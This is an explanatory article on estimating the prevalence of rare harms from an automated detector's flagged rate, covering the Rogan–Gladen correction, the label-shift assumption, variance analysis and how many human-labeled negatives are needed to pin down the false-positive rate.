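# How many human labels it takes to estimate a harm detector's false-positive rate

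## Why false positives dominate a count of rare harms

Companies that run AI systems or online platforms often want to know the prevalence of a harm, written θ, such as the share of a chatbot's conversations that encourage self-harm or the share of video views that go to content breaking the rules. One way to estimate it is to draw items at random and have people judge them. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a measure of this kind for YouTube, the "Violative View Rate", based on human review of a sample of views. Firstpost's *YouTube discloses new 'Violative View Rate' metric* (2021) put it at 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020. Other harms are rarer still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) warned that conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so uncommon that small differences in measurement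 can change the reported numbers a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported the company's estimate that about 0.07% of users (not conversations) active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Human review is slow and costly when a harm is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 items contains about ten harmful ones. The usual remedy is a detector, an automated procedure that reads an item and either flags it as harmful or lets it pass. It may be a list of word patterns, a trained classifier, or a large language model (LLM) with written instructions, known as an LLM judge. A detector can check every item, and the share it flags is the flagged rate, p. For a rare harm, p can be wrong by a factor of ten as an estimate of prevalence.

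Suppose the true prevalence, θ, is 0.1%. A detector flags 90% of harmful items (its recall, r, which medical writers call sensitivity) and 1% of harmless items (its false-positive rate, f, which is 1 − specificity). Out of a million items, 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. The detector flags 900 of the harmful items and 9,990 of the harmless ones, or 10,890 in total. The flagged rate is therefore 1.089%, nearly eleven times the prevalence. Only 900 of the flags, about 8%, are correct, and this share is the detector's precision. Later calculations use the same values of θ, r and f.

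A false-positive rate of 1% is not a pessimistic assumption. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 configurations of LLM judges on conversations between people and AI companions, and their false-positive rates on the harmless conversations ranged from 3% to 90%. Rates in deployment may well be lower than these, because benchmark conversations are probably harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

A low f offers little protection, though, unless it is also small relative to θ. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word patterns to find users' hostile speech toward AI assistants. The patterns for hate matched only 0.010% of user turns, so their false-positive rate cannot have been much above one in ten thousand. Yet an LLM judge accepted only 1.3% of a sample of the matches, and the paper dropped the category from its interpretation as "essentially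 measurement noise".

Test results on balanced data can hide how many alerts would be false when harms are rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images and calculated how often their alerts would be right if only 1% of images were synthetic. The figure was 57% for a single detector and 13% for an ensemble of detectors, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times higher. This reversed the practical conclusion from the paper's own test results, which had favored the ensemble.

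### Correcting the flagged rate

Flags come from two sources. Harmful items make up a share θ of the total and the detector flags a share r of them, which contributes rθ. Harmless items make up 1 − θ and the detector flags a share f of them, which contributes f(1 − θ). So

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = f + (r − f)θ. With no harm at all the flagged rate is f, and it climbs from there in proportion to the prevalence. Subtracting f and dividing by r − f gives the corrected estimate:

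θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

In the running example, this is (1.089% − 1%) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.089% / 0.89, which gives the true rate of 0.1%. The correction subtracts the 10,000 flags that a million harmless items would have produced, then divides the remaining 890 by 0.89 to get 1,000 harmful items.

Estimating f and r requires human labels, so both estimates come from a validation set, a collection of items that have both a human label and a detector output. The harmful items in the set give an estimate of r. The estimate of f is the share of labeled negatives (items that human reviewers judged harmless) that the detector flagged.

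Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, derived this formula for medical tests after showing that the frequency of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Epidemiologists still call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, derived the same formula from the two-by-two table of a classifier's hits and errors. He wanted to count things like the news articles about terrorism each month, and he cared less about which articles they were. Across 21 text-classification tasks, he found that counting the flags gave consistently biased estimates. His version is known as adjusted counting, though *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates* notes that others had derived it before him. Recent work on LLM judges uses the formula unchanged, for instance *Efficient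 Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, illustrates the correction with a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. With those values, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. But the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. With no false positives among those 32, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been below zero.

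### The label-shift assumption

The correction takes f and r from the validation set and applies them to other data, such as next month's traffic. This is valid under an assumption called label shift, which here means that the prevalence may differ between the two populations but f and r are the same in both. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses a stronger form of the assumption, in which the items within each class have the same distribution in both populations and only the class proportions change. The paper proves that any fixed detector then keeps its error rates, which is all the correction requires.

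Their motivating case is a program that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. It flags about 0.1% of patients in the autumn and 5% in January. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both seasons, and so do healthy lungs, the jump must come from a change in prevalence, and the correction can recover that change. Precision, however, depends on prevalence. In the running example, a rise in prevalence from 0.1% to 1% leaves f and r unchanged but raises precision from 8% to 48%. So precision measured in one population is not a reliable guide to precision in another, even when label shift holds perfectly. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) contrasts label shift with covariate shift, the more familiar assumption in machine learning, under which the mix of items changes but the probability that a given item is harmful does not.

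Lipton and colleagues also extend the correction to many classes with a method they call black-box shift estimation, which is useful when a detector sorts content into several kinds of harm and mixes them up. The method starts from a confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the detector outputs class i for an item that belongs to class j. Multiplying this matrix by the list of true prevalences gives the output rates, so multiplying the output rates by the inverse matrix gives the prevalences. With two classes, the determinant of the matrix is r − f, so the matrix is invertible only if r and f differ. Edwards and colleagues explain that the simple formula has the same condition, because a detector that flags harmful and harmless items equally often provides no information about prevalence.

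The confusion matrix uses only the detector's final decision, so it loses the detail in the detector's scores. Garg and colleagues found that a method using the full scores can have a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower if the scores are well-calibrated probabilities.

Assuming label shift is probably less safe for harm detectors than for X-rays. The false-positive rate, f, is an average over every kind of harmless item, and a detector's mistakes tend to cluster in a few kinds. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that false positives from their LLM labeler at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, are rarely innocuous. Most are borderline material that the policy only just allows. If so, f rises whenever borderline material becomes more common, even though the detector treats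 each item as before. A news event that prompts thousands of harmless questions about violence could do this to a chatbot's detector, and the resulting rise in the flagged rate would look the same as an increase in harm.

### Why missed harms matter less

The raw count has two faults, false alarms and missed harms, and they do not behave alike. Subtracting θ from p and dividing by θ gives the relative bias of the flagged rate:

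(p − θ) / θ = f/θ − (1 − r + f)

In the running example this is 10 − 0.11 = 9.89, an overstatement of 989%. The recall appears only in the second term, which does not depend on the prevalence. Missed harms can at worst cancel the whole count, a bias of −100%. The first term has no ceiling, and it doubles every time the prevalence halves. The same detector, with f = 1% and r = 90%, gives the following results as a harm becomes rarer:

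| True prevalence | Flagged rate | Precision of the flags | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% | −1% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% | +89% |
| 0.1% | 1.089% | 8% | +989% |
| 0.01% | 1.009% | 0.9% | +9,989% |

The harm is ten times rarer in the last row than in the row above it, but the flagged rate differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Even a much better detector can greatly overstate the number of rare harms. Dobi and colleagues work through a case with a prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the running example. The raw count is still about 90% too high, and roughly half of the flags are false. Raising recall to 100% would increase the overstatement slightly, to about 100%, because missed harms would no longer offset some of the false alarms. Reducing the overstatement to 10% at the original recall would require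 a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, or one wrongly flagged item per 5,000 harmless ones. This is why Pinterest tunes its labeling prompts to minimize false positives and treats recall as a constraint.

False positives and missed harms cancel when the prevalence equals f / (1 − r + f), which is about 9% in the running example. The raw count overstates the harm below this prevalence and understates it above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for LLM judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. If a judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, its errors cancel when 75% of the answers are correct.

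For common categories, missed positives can therefore outnumber false positives, making the raw count too low. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes an LLM classifier that marked 56.4% of about 4,000 records as positive. With its measured recall of 73.5% and specificity of 77.8%, the two kinds of error would cancel out at a true rate near 46%. Correcting for them raised the estimate to 66.6%.

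Low recall can still make a count badly wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an LLM judge that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. At that recall, even a detector with no false positives would count only about a fifth of the harms. If the detector flags nothing, there is no count to scale up, and the paper concludes that the true prevalence can't be inferred from a flagged rate near zero.

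Uncertainty about the recall r matters less than uncertainty about f, as long as r is reasonably high, because r affects only the divisor in the corrected estimate. In the running example, taking r as 80% instead of 90% changes the estimate from 0.1% to 0.113%. An error in f changes the difference p − f, which is small because p and f are nearly equal, so even a small error in f can change the estimate substantially.

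Many validation sets are too small to catch such an error. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI conversations may disempower their users, checked its main classifiers against human labels on 50 conversations. It did less checking for outcomes that had occurred, because they were rare. A detector with f = 1% makes an average of 0.5 mistakes in 50 harmless conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 94 negatives to estimate a false-positive rate of 3.2% for a classifier that compares peer reviews. It set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the flagged rate fell below 3.2%. Forman also clipped estimates that fell outside the possible range. A zero produced by clipping is weak evidence that the harm is absent.

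In the running example, p − f is 1.089% − 1.000%, or 0.089 percentage points. If the validation set had put f at 1.1% instead of 1.0%, an error most people would consider negligible, the corrected estimate would be (1.089% − 1.1%) / (0.90 − 0.011), or −0.012%. With f at 0.9%, the estimate would be 0.21%, about twice the true prevalence of 0.1%.

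## How error in the false-positive rate reaches the prevalence estimate

The corrected estimate, (p − f)/(r − f), combines three measured rates, each with sampling error. The examples above assumed an error of a tenth of a percentage point in f, but planning a validation set requires knowing how large such errors usually are and how much each one changes the estimate. The delta method, a standard approximation, gives both by treating the formula as linear near the true values.

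### Deriving the variance

The detector scores three samples to supply the rates. N items of ordinary traffic give p, n₀ labeled negatives give f, and n₁ labeled positives (items that reviewers judged harmful) give r. The derivative of the corrected estimate with respect to each rate measures how far the estimate moves per unit of error in that rate.

The flagged rate p appears only in the numerator, so its derivative is 1/(r − f). The false-positive rate f appears in both numerator and denominator, and the quotient rule gives

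[−(r − f) + (p − f)] / (r − f)² = −(r − p) / (r − f)²

Since θ = (p − f)/(r − f), it follows that 1 − θ = (r − p)/(r − f), and the derivative simplifies to −(1 − θ)/(r − f). The recall r appears only in the denominator. Its derivative is −(p − f)/(r − f)², or −θ/(r − f). Small errors Δp, Δf and Δr therefore change the estimate by about

Δθ ≈ [Δp − (1 − θ)Δf − θΔr] / (r − f)

An error in f is weighted by 1 − θ, which is nearly 1, while an error in r is weighted by only θ. In the running example, the weights are 0.999 and 0.001. Overstating f by 0.1 percentage points lowers the estimate by 0.999 × 0.1 / 0.89, or 0.112 points, in line with the exact result above. Overstating r by the same amount lowers the estimate by about 0.0001 points.

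If the three samples do not overlap, their errors are independent. The variance of the estimate is then the sum of the three separate variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. A rate measured on n items has the binomial variance, rate × (1 − rate)/n, so

Var ≈ [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/n₁] / (r − f)²

In *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, Rosin, Cole and colleagues (2021) credit this variance to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper. They prove that the estimate follows a normal distribution once all three samples are large, so the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval. Lee and colleagues derive the same expression for LLM judges. Dobi and colleagues use it for policy violations at Pinterest, adjusting the first term for a weighted sample of traffic.

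### What each term costs to reduce

The first term shrinks as the detector scores more traffic, which takes only computing time. The second shrinks as people label more harmless items. At a prevalence of 0.1%, these are easy to find, since 999 of every 1,000 random items are harmless. The third shrinks as people label more harmful items, but reviewers would have to read about 200,000 random items to find 200 of them. However, this term is already tiny because it is multiplied by θ².

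Suppose a team scores 10 million items and has 2,000 labeled negatives and 200 labeled positives. Each source of error then contributes as follows:

| Rate | Sample | Standard error it would cause alone (percentage points) | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, p | 10,000,000 scored items | 0.0037 | 0.02% |
| False-positive rate, f | 2,000 labeled negatives | 0.250 | 99.97% |
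| Recall, r | 200 labeled positives | 0.0024 | 0.01% |

The total standard error is 0.25 percentage points, two and a half times the true prevalence. The 95% interval runs from about −0.39% to 0.59%, so the data are compatible with no harm and with six times the true prevalence.

Scoring 100 million items instead of 10 million would leave the standard error at 0.25 points, and scoring only 10,000 would raise it to 0.28. When harm is rare, p and f are nearly equal, and so are p(1 − p) and f(1 − f), so the ratio of the first term to the second is roughly n₀/N. Once the scored traffic is several times larger than the set of labeled negatives, scoring more barely reduces the standard error. Lee and colleagues make the more general point that as the scored set grows, the human labels alone determine the length of the interval. Knowing r exactly would not help either.

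For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when the ratio of negatives to positives equals (1 − θ)√(f(1 − f)) divided by θ√(r(1 − r)). In the running example, that is about 330 negatives for each positive. Lee and colleagues simplify the calculation by assuming that both error rates are close to zero and using the flagged rate in place of the prevalence. Here the flagged rate is eleven times the prevalence, so their shortcut gives a ratio of 29 to one. The mistake is harmless because either ratio assigns nearly all the labels to negatives, whereas an even split would roughly double the variance. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues base the size of their validation budgets on the negatives.

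Without the detector, reviewers could label 2,000 random items and report the share they judge harmful. The standard error would be 0.07 percentage points, less than a third of the 0.25 above. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than this direct estimate, assuming that the labels are a random sample of the traffic and that scoring is free. If a judge is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless items, the correction does better only when the prevalence is above about 1%. At a recall of 90% and a prevalence of 0.1%, it does so only if the false-positive rate is about 0.07% or lower. They also tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to do better at any prevalence.

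So a team that labels a fresh random sample of its traffic should use those labels for more than estimating f and r. The correction is more useful when the labels already exist, from an earlier period or another population with the same error rates. Other designs, described in later sections, use the detector to choose which items people label.

### How precisely f must be known

Since nearly all the variance comes from f, a target for the prevalence estimate translates directly into a target for f. Let h be the half-width of the 95% interval for f. An error of h in f moves the estimate by about h/(r − f), ignoring the factor 1 − θ. For the prevalence to be within a relative tolerance ε, meaning plus or minus εθ, the requirement is

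h ≤ ε · θ · (r − f)

In the running example with ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.1% × 0.89, or 0.0445 percentage points. To report the prevalence as 0.1% plus or minus 0.05 points, we must therefore know that the false-positive rate is between 0.956% and 1.044%. The 2,000 negatives above give f only to within 0.44 points, a margin about ten times too wide. Because the half-width shrinks with the square root of n₀, reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many labels.

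The product θ(r − f) equals p − f, the part of the flagged rate that harm accounts for. The rule therefore requires the error in f to be no larger than a fraction ε of that excess. At ε = 1 the interval for the prevalence just reaches zero, so this is the weakest precision that can establish that there is any harm. With r at 90% and f at 1%, the largest permissible half-widths on f, in percentage points, are:

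| Prevalence | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.445 | 0.178 |
| 0.1% | 0.089 | 0.0445 | 0.0178 |
| 0.01% | 0.0089 | 0.00445 | 0.00178 |

The rule requires a value for the prevalence, which the study is meant to estimate. Dobi and colleagues start from a rough value taken from a small pilot or a neighboring policy area. A cautious alternative is to plan for the lowest prevalence that would still matter to a decision. If the true prevalence is lower than that, the estimate will miss the relative tolerance, but its absolute error will stay about the same.

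The rule also assigns the entire error allowance to f, which is safe when the tolerance is wide. A given error in r changes the prevalence estimate by the same percentage however rare the harm is. With 200 positives, the 95% half-width due to r is about 5% of the prevalence. Combining that with a tolerance of 50%, by taking the square root of the sum of squares, barely changes the total. Someone aiming for plus or minus 10% would have to allow for error in r as well.

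Correction adds noise to the estimate and is not always worthwhile. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure, and as a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the estimated f reaches about a tenth of the flagged rate. In the running example f is 92% of the flagged rate, so the estimate has to be corrected. The rule makes sense for a labeler with very few false positives, but establishing that f is below a tenth of a small flagged rate takes many labeled negatives.

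### Why a weak detector magnifies every error

All three terms are divided by (r − f)², so the standard error is divided by r − f. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) identifies r − f as Youden's J, a common measure of a test's quality equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one.

At 90% recall, dividing by 0.89 enlarges an error in f by 12%. If recall were 50%, with f still at 1%, the divisor would be 0.49 and the error would roughly double. At 20% recall, the error would grow more than fivefold, and the standard error that 2,000 labeled negatives contribute to the prevalence estimate would be 1.17 percentage points instead of 0.25. The number of labels required for a given precision grows with the square of this magnification, so the detector with 20% recall requires 22 times as many negatives as the one with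 90%. Low recall therefore makes the correction less precise, even though missed harms hardly affect its size when harm is rare, as the previous section showed.

*Catching One in Five* describes a judge with a recall of about 20%. The paper treats the corrected figure as accurate only to an order of magnitude for batches in which the judge flags something, and concludes that any nonzero rate from such a judge is an undercount of unknown but large size. That conclusion depends on the judge having almost no false positives. With a recall of 20%, a false-positive rate of 1% and a prevalence of 0.1%, the flagged rate would be 1.02%, about ten times the true prevalence.

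Lee and colleagues examine a judge that has the same accuracy, q, on both classes. They find that the corrected estimate needs roughly 2q/(2q − 1)² validation labels before its average error is smaller than that of the raw count. For q = 0.9 that is about three labels, and for q = 0.51 about 2,550. These numbers concern only the average error, and for rare harms the spread around the average is a much bigger problem.

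Most detectors produce a score, and moving the threshold changes r and f together. For estimating prevalence, the threshold should minimize √(f(1 − f)) / (r − f) rather than maximize recall. Suppose a stricter threshold cut recall from 90% to 50% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%. The divisor would fall from 0.89 to 0.499, but the numerator would fall proportionally more, and the same precision would take about a third as many labeled negatives. A threshold that suits a moderation team, which wants to catch most harms, may therefore be a poor one for measurement.

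### Negative estimates

The prevalence estimate is negative whenever the estimated f exceeds the observed flagged rate p, which happens often if f is poorly known. In the running example, 2,000 labeled negatives should produce 20 false positives on average. If they produce 22 or more, the estimated f is at least 1.1%, above the flagged rate of 1.089%, and the prevalence estimate is negative. Sampling error alone causes this slightly more than one time in three.

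*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* calls a negative prevalence meaningless. That is true if the value is taken literally, but a negative estimate still shows that the noise in f is at least as large as the excess that harm produces. Rosin and colleagues met this problem in data from a study of 2,973 people without symptoms in North Carolina, where the share testing positive for coronavirus antibodies was below the false-positive rate measured on 277 pre-pandemic blood samples.

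The common remedy is to replace negative estimates with zero. This cut-off can only bring a single estimate closer to the truth, since the true prevalence cannot be negative, but it raises the average of many estimates. Without it, the errors largely cancel, and the formula that Lee and colleagues derive for the remaining bias gives about −0.0006 percentage points in the running example. The cut-off reduces the underestimates but leaves the overestimates unchanged, so they no longer cancel. If many teams each drew their own 2,000 negatives and applied the cut-off, their estimates would average about 0.16% when the truth was 0.1%, and about 0.1% when there was no harm at all.

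Rosin and colleagues saw this effect in simulations with 250 known negatives, 40 known positives and a main sample of 2,500, repeated 10,000 times per scenario. The estimate was generally unbiased, but it was too high when the prevalence was 5% or less and the specificity 95% or less. When they removed the truncation, the bias fell below 0.2 percentage points in every scenario, so truncation had caused most of it.

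A cut-off also depends on an uncertain number. The 3.2% threshold in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* comes from only three false positives and has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

Whether to keep negative values depends on what they are for. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps them because its method updates a classifier repeatedly as the mix of classes changes, and relies on the errors averaging out over many rounds. Its guarantee assumes enough labeled data to treat the detector's error rates as known exactly, an assumption that fails for rare harms. Lipton and colleagues cut their weights off at zero when retraining a classifier, because a negative weight would reward it for making mistakes. Tracking prevalence is closer to the first use, so it is better to store the untruncated estimate for later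 averaging, even if the published figure stops at zero. But averaging helps only if the validation sets differ, because twelve monthly estimates that use the same estimate of f all share its error.

### The error bound for black-box shift estimation

Theorem 3 of Lipton and colleagues bounds the error of black-box shift estimation, the many-class version of the correction, without relying on a large-sample approximation. Using this bound to calculate the required number of labels gives an absurd result when the harm is rare.

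The theorem works with weights. The weight of a class is its share of the new traffic divided by its share of the validation set, and w is the list of these weights. With k classes, n validation labels and m unlabeled items (the N of the earlier formula), the theorem states that

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here ŵ is the estimated list, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The first term in the brackets comes from the validation labels and is larger when the two populations differ more. The second comes from the unlabeled traffic and approaches zero as the detector scores more of it. A second inequality bounds the error in the class shares by multiplying the error in the weights by the square of the largest class share in the validation set, then adding a term for the uncertainty in those shares.

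The important quantity is σ, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which measures how close the matrix is to having no inverse. Unlike the matrix in the previous section, this one contains joint probabilities, such as the probability that an item is harmful and the detector flags it, so each column also reflects how common its class is in the validation set. If the set has the natural prevalence, the column for harmful items contains rθ and (1 − r)θ. The smallest singular value can't exceed the length of any column, and this column's length is at most θ, so σ ≤ θ. Lipton and colleagues note that a perfect detector's σ equals the share of the rarest class, which here is θ.

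The theorem applies only if n > 80 log(n)/σ², with the natural logarithm. This condition keeps the sampling error in the estimated matrix below half of σ, so that the matrix can be inverted safely. At a prevalence of 0.1%, even a perfect detector needs about 1.7 billion labels to meet the condition. The running example's detector has a σ of about 0.0009 and needs about 2.1 billion. In a validation set that is half harmful and half harmless, the same detector has a σ of about 0.44 and needs about 3,400 labels. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise building a set with equal numbers from each class if it is possible to choose which items to label. However, finding the 1,700 harmful items for such a set by random sampling at 0.1% prevalence would mean reading about 1.7 million items.

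Neither number is a sensible target for how many labels to collect, because meeting the condition only makes the bound valid, and the bound may still be very wide. With the constants from the paper's proof, the half-and-half set would need more than 20 billion labels before the theorem guaranteed an estimate within 50% of the true prevalence.

The main reason is that the bound shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the false-positive rate f. The delta method uses the variance f(1 − f), which is small when false positives are rare. The proof of Theorem 3 instead uses general inequalities (Hoeffding's and a matrix version of Bernstein's) with the same variance cap for every detector. If f fell from 1% to 0.01%, the half-and-half set would need about 3,350 labels instead of 3,400 to meet the condition. Under the delta method, the number of negatives needed for a given precision would fall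 about a hundredfold.

The bound is loose for two more reasons. First, it holds with probability at least 1 − 3k/n¹⁰ − 2k/m¹⁰, which is far stricter than 95% for any realistic sample. Second, it multiplies every error by the largest class share when it converts weights to shares. At natural prevalence, the weight of the harmful class is the hard one to estimate, and the bound multiplies its error by 0.999 when the correct factor is 0.001. The theorem is meant to show that the method converges for any detector with an invertible matrix, and how balance and detector quality help. A loose bound is enough for that, but the variance formula is the right tool for choosing n₀.

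Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, address the instability itself. They point out that in a small sample the estimated matrix can be arbitrarily close to having no inverse, which can make the estimated weights arbitrarily bad. Their method estimates the shift (the difference between each weight and 1) and penalizes large shifts. A second setting, λ, can then shrink the estimated shift further. The estimate is ignored at λ = 0 and used in full at λ = 1. Their error bound needs no minimum sample size of the kind in Theorem 3, and it improves on that theorem's bound by a factor of about k, which is a small gain with only two classes.

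The method also biases every estimate toward the validation set's prevalence, because it pulls the estimated shift toward zero, and a shift of zero means that the new traffic has the same class shares as the validation set. This bias can be worth accepting when training a classifier. In one of their experiments with images of handwritten digits, ignoring the shift worked best with very few unlabeled items, a partial correction with between 10 and 500, and the full correction with more than 1,000.

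This trade-off is much worse for reporting the prevalence of a rare harm. If the validation set has last year's prevalence, a real increase will look smaller than it is. If half the set is harmful, the estimate moves toward 50%, and setting λ to 0.9 would turn a true prevalence of 0.1% into an estimate of 5.1%, even when the shift is estimated perfectly.

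## How many human-labeled negatives are needed

To keep the prevalence estimate within its tolerance, the half-width of the 95% interval for f must not exceed ε · θ · (r − f). With n₀ labeled negatives, that half-width is about 1.96 · √(f(1 − f)/n₀). Setting the two equal and solving for n₀ gives the number of negatives that people have to label:

n₀ ≈ 1.96² · f(1 − f) / [(r − f)² · ε² · θ²]

In the running example with ε = 0.5, a tolerance of plus or minus 50%, the numerator is 3.84 × 0.0099, or 0.038, and the denominator is 0.89² × 0.5² × 0.001², or 0.000000198. The result is about 192,000 labeled negatives. At one item a minute, labeling them would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. If f were 0.1% instead of 1%, about 19,000 labels would be enough. With f at 1%, a tolerance of plus or minus 20% requires 1.2 million negatives, and plus or minus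 100% requires 48,000.

With r at 90% and ε at 0.5, the formula gives these numbers of labeled negatives:

| False-positive rate | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.1% | Prevalence 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,900 | 192,000 | 19.2 million |
| 0.1% | 190* | 19,000 | 1.9 million |
| 0.01% | 19* | 1,900* | 190,000 |

The asterisks mark samples that would contain less than one false positive on average. The formula is unreliable for these samples, and the rule of three, explained below, gives larger and safer sample sizes.

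For small rates, every entry in the table is approximately n₀ = 19 · f/θ², where f is the false-positive rate and θ is the prevalence. Doubling the false-positive rate doubles the number of labels needed. Prevalence is squared because the tolerance is a share of the prevalence, so a harm ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many labels. To measure the rarer harm with the same number of labels, a team would need a detector with a false-positive rate a hundred times lower.

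The top row describes a common situation. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports on 21 LLM evaluators that check the output of MagicSchool's educational AI. It concludes that a mature set of evaluators fails mainly through false positives, and that even at a 1% rate, false flags swamp the rare real failures. Some of MagicSchool's evaluators use a panel of judges and stop at the first one that passes the item, so an item is flagged only if every judge fails it. Changes like this can take less work than labeling, since n₀ is proportional to f, but they must not lower recall too much. Halving f in the running example saves no labels if recall also falls from 90% to about 64%. MagicSchool guarded against such losses with a pool of severe cases that an evaluator should always catch.

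The formula includes only the error in f, so the detector should score many more items than people label. With 192,000 negatives, the variance is about 2% higher than the formula gives if the detector scores 10 million items, and about 21% higher if it scores 1 million.

If the question is whether a harm stays below a limit, the tolerable error in f depends on how far the harm's rate is from that limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit α on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's flagged rate, f + (r − f)α, with f and r estimated from a small human-labeled set. In the running example, a limit of 0.2% means the flagged rate must stay below 1% + 0.89 × 0.2%, or 1.178%. The flagged rate is 1.089%, only 0.089 points lower, so an error of that size in f would hide the difference.

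This corresponds to ε = 1, or 48,000 negatives. With that many, however, the upper end of the interval falls on the limit on average, so about half of such studies would fail to show that the harm is below the limit. An 80% chance of success in a one-sided test at the 5% level requires about 77,000 negatives, because 1.96² in the formula becomes (1.645 + 0.842)².

### Counting false positives instead of labels

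The precision of the estimate of f depends mostly on k, the number of false positives in the validation set. The standard error is about f/√k. The relative standard error is therefore about 22% for a set of 2,000 negatives with 20 false positives, and about 2.3% for a set of 192,000 with 1,920.

Written this way, the requirement is

k ≈ (1.96/ε)² · [f / (θ(r − f))]²

The square brackets contain the false-positive rate divided by the amount that harm adds to the flagged rate. In the running example this ratio is 1% / 0.089%, or 11.2, and at ε = 0.5 the formula gives about 1,900 false positives. If f equals the prevalence, about 19 are enough, whether the harm affects one item in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Rarer harms still take more labels, because f is then lower too and people must label more negatives to find each false positive.

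The count also makes a published validation easy to judge. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used an LLM judge to find sensitive diagnoses in text generated by medical language models. A human annotator labeled 300 of these outputs without seeing the judge's answers. The judge had made 19 false positives and missed no positives, which implies 268 negatives and a false-positive rate of about 7%. With 19 false positives, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 10%. An interval that wide would support a prevalence estimate accurate to within 50% only if the prevalence were about 7% or more.

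The same 19 errors were more useful for repairing the judge than for estimating its false-positive rate. In 15 of them, the judge had cited only symptoms as evidence of a diagnosis. People then reviewed the judge's symptom-only verdicts and changed 890 of 1,084 labels on model outputs from positive to negative. A few hundred labels can show what kinds of mistakes a detector makes, but a precise estimate of how often it makes them takes many more.

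Testing more known negatives made the prevalence estimate from an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, more precise. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed the survey's 3,330 tests, of which 50 were positive, in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test*. The first validation data had 371 known negatives, with three false positives. Using these data, the corrected prevalence was 0.85%, with an interval from 0% to 2.06%, so all 50 positives could have been false. The study team then added 2,953 known negatives, for a total of 3,324 with 16 false positives. The estimate rose to 1.24%, and the interval narrowed to between 0.68% and 1.87%.

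By the variance formula, f accounted for more than four fifths of the variance with the first validation set and less than a quarter with the second. The 3,330 survey tests were then the main source of error, so a third batch of negatives would have helped much less. With an automated detector, the number of items scored is rarely the main source of error, because scoring more takes little compute.

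Too few negatives can shift an estimate as well as widen its interval. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) simulated Bayesian estimates of COVID-19 antibody prevalence, which combine the data with prior assumptions about each rate. A smaller sample of known negatives lowered the estimated prevalence when the test's specificity was close to 1 and raised it when specificity was lower. This is probably because a small sample leaves more weight on the prior assumptions about specificity, which pull the specificity estimate toward a middling value.

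### When no false positives appear

A very good detector may make no mistakes on the validation set. The estimated false-positive rate f is then zero, and so is its estimated variance, f(1 − f)/n₀. Taken literally, a variance of zero would mean that ten correctly classified negatives are enough to establish that the false-positive rate is exactly zero.

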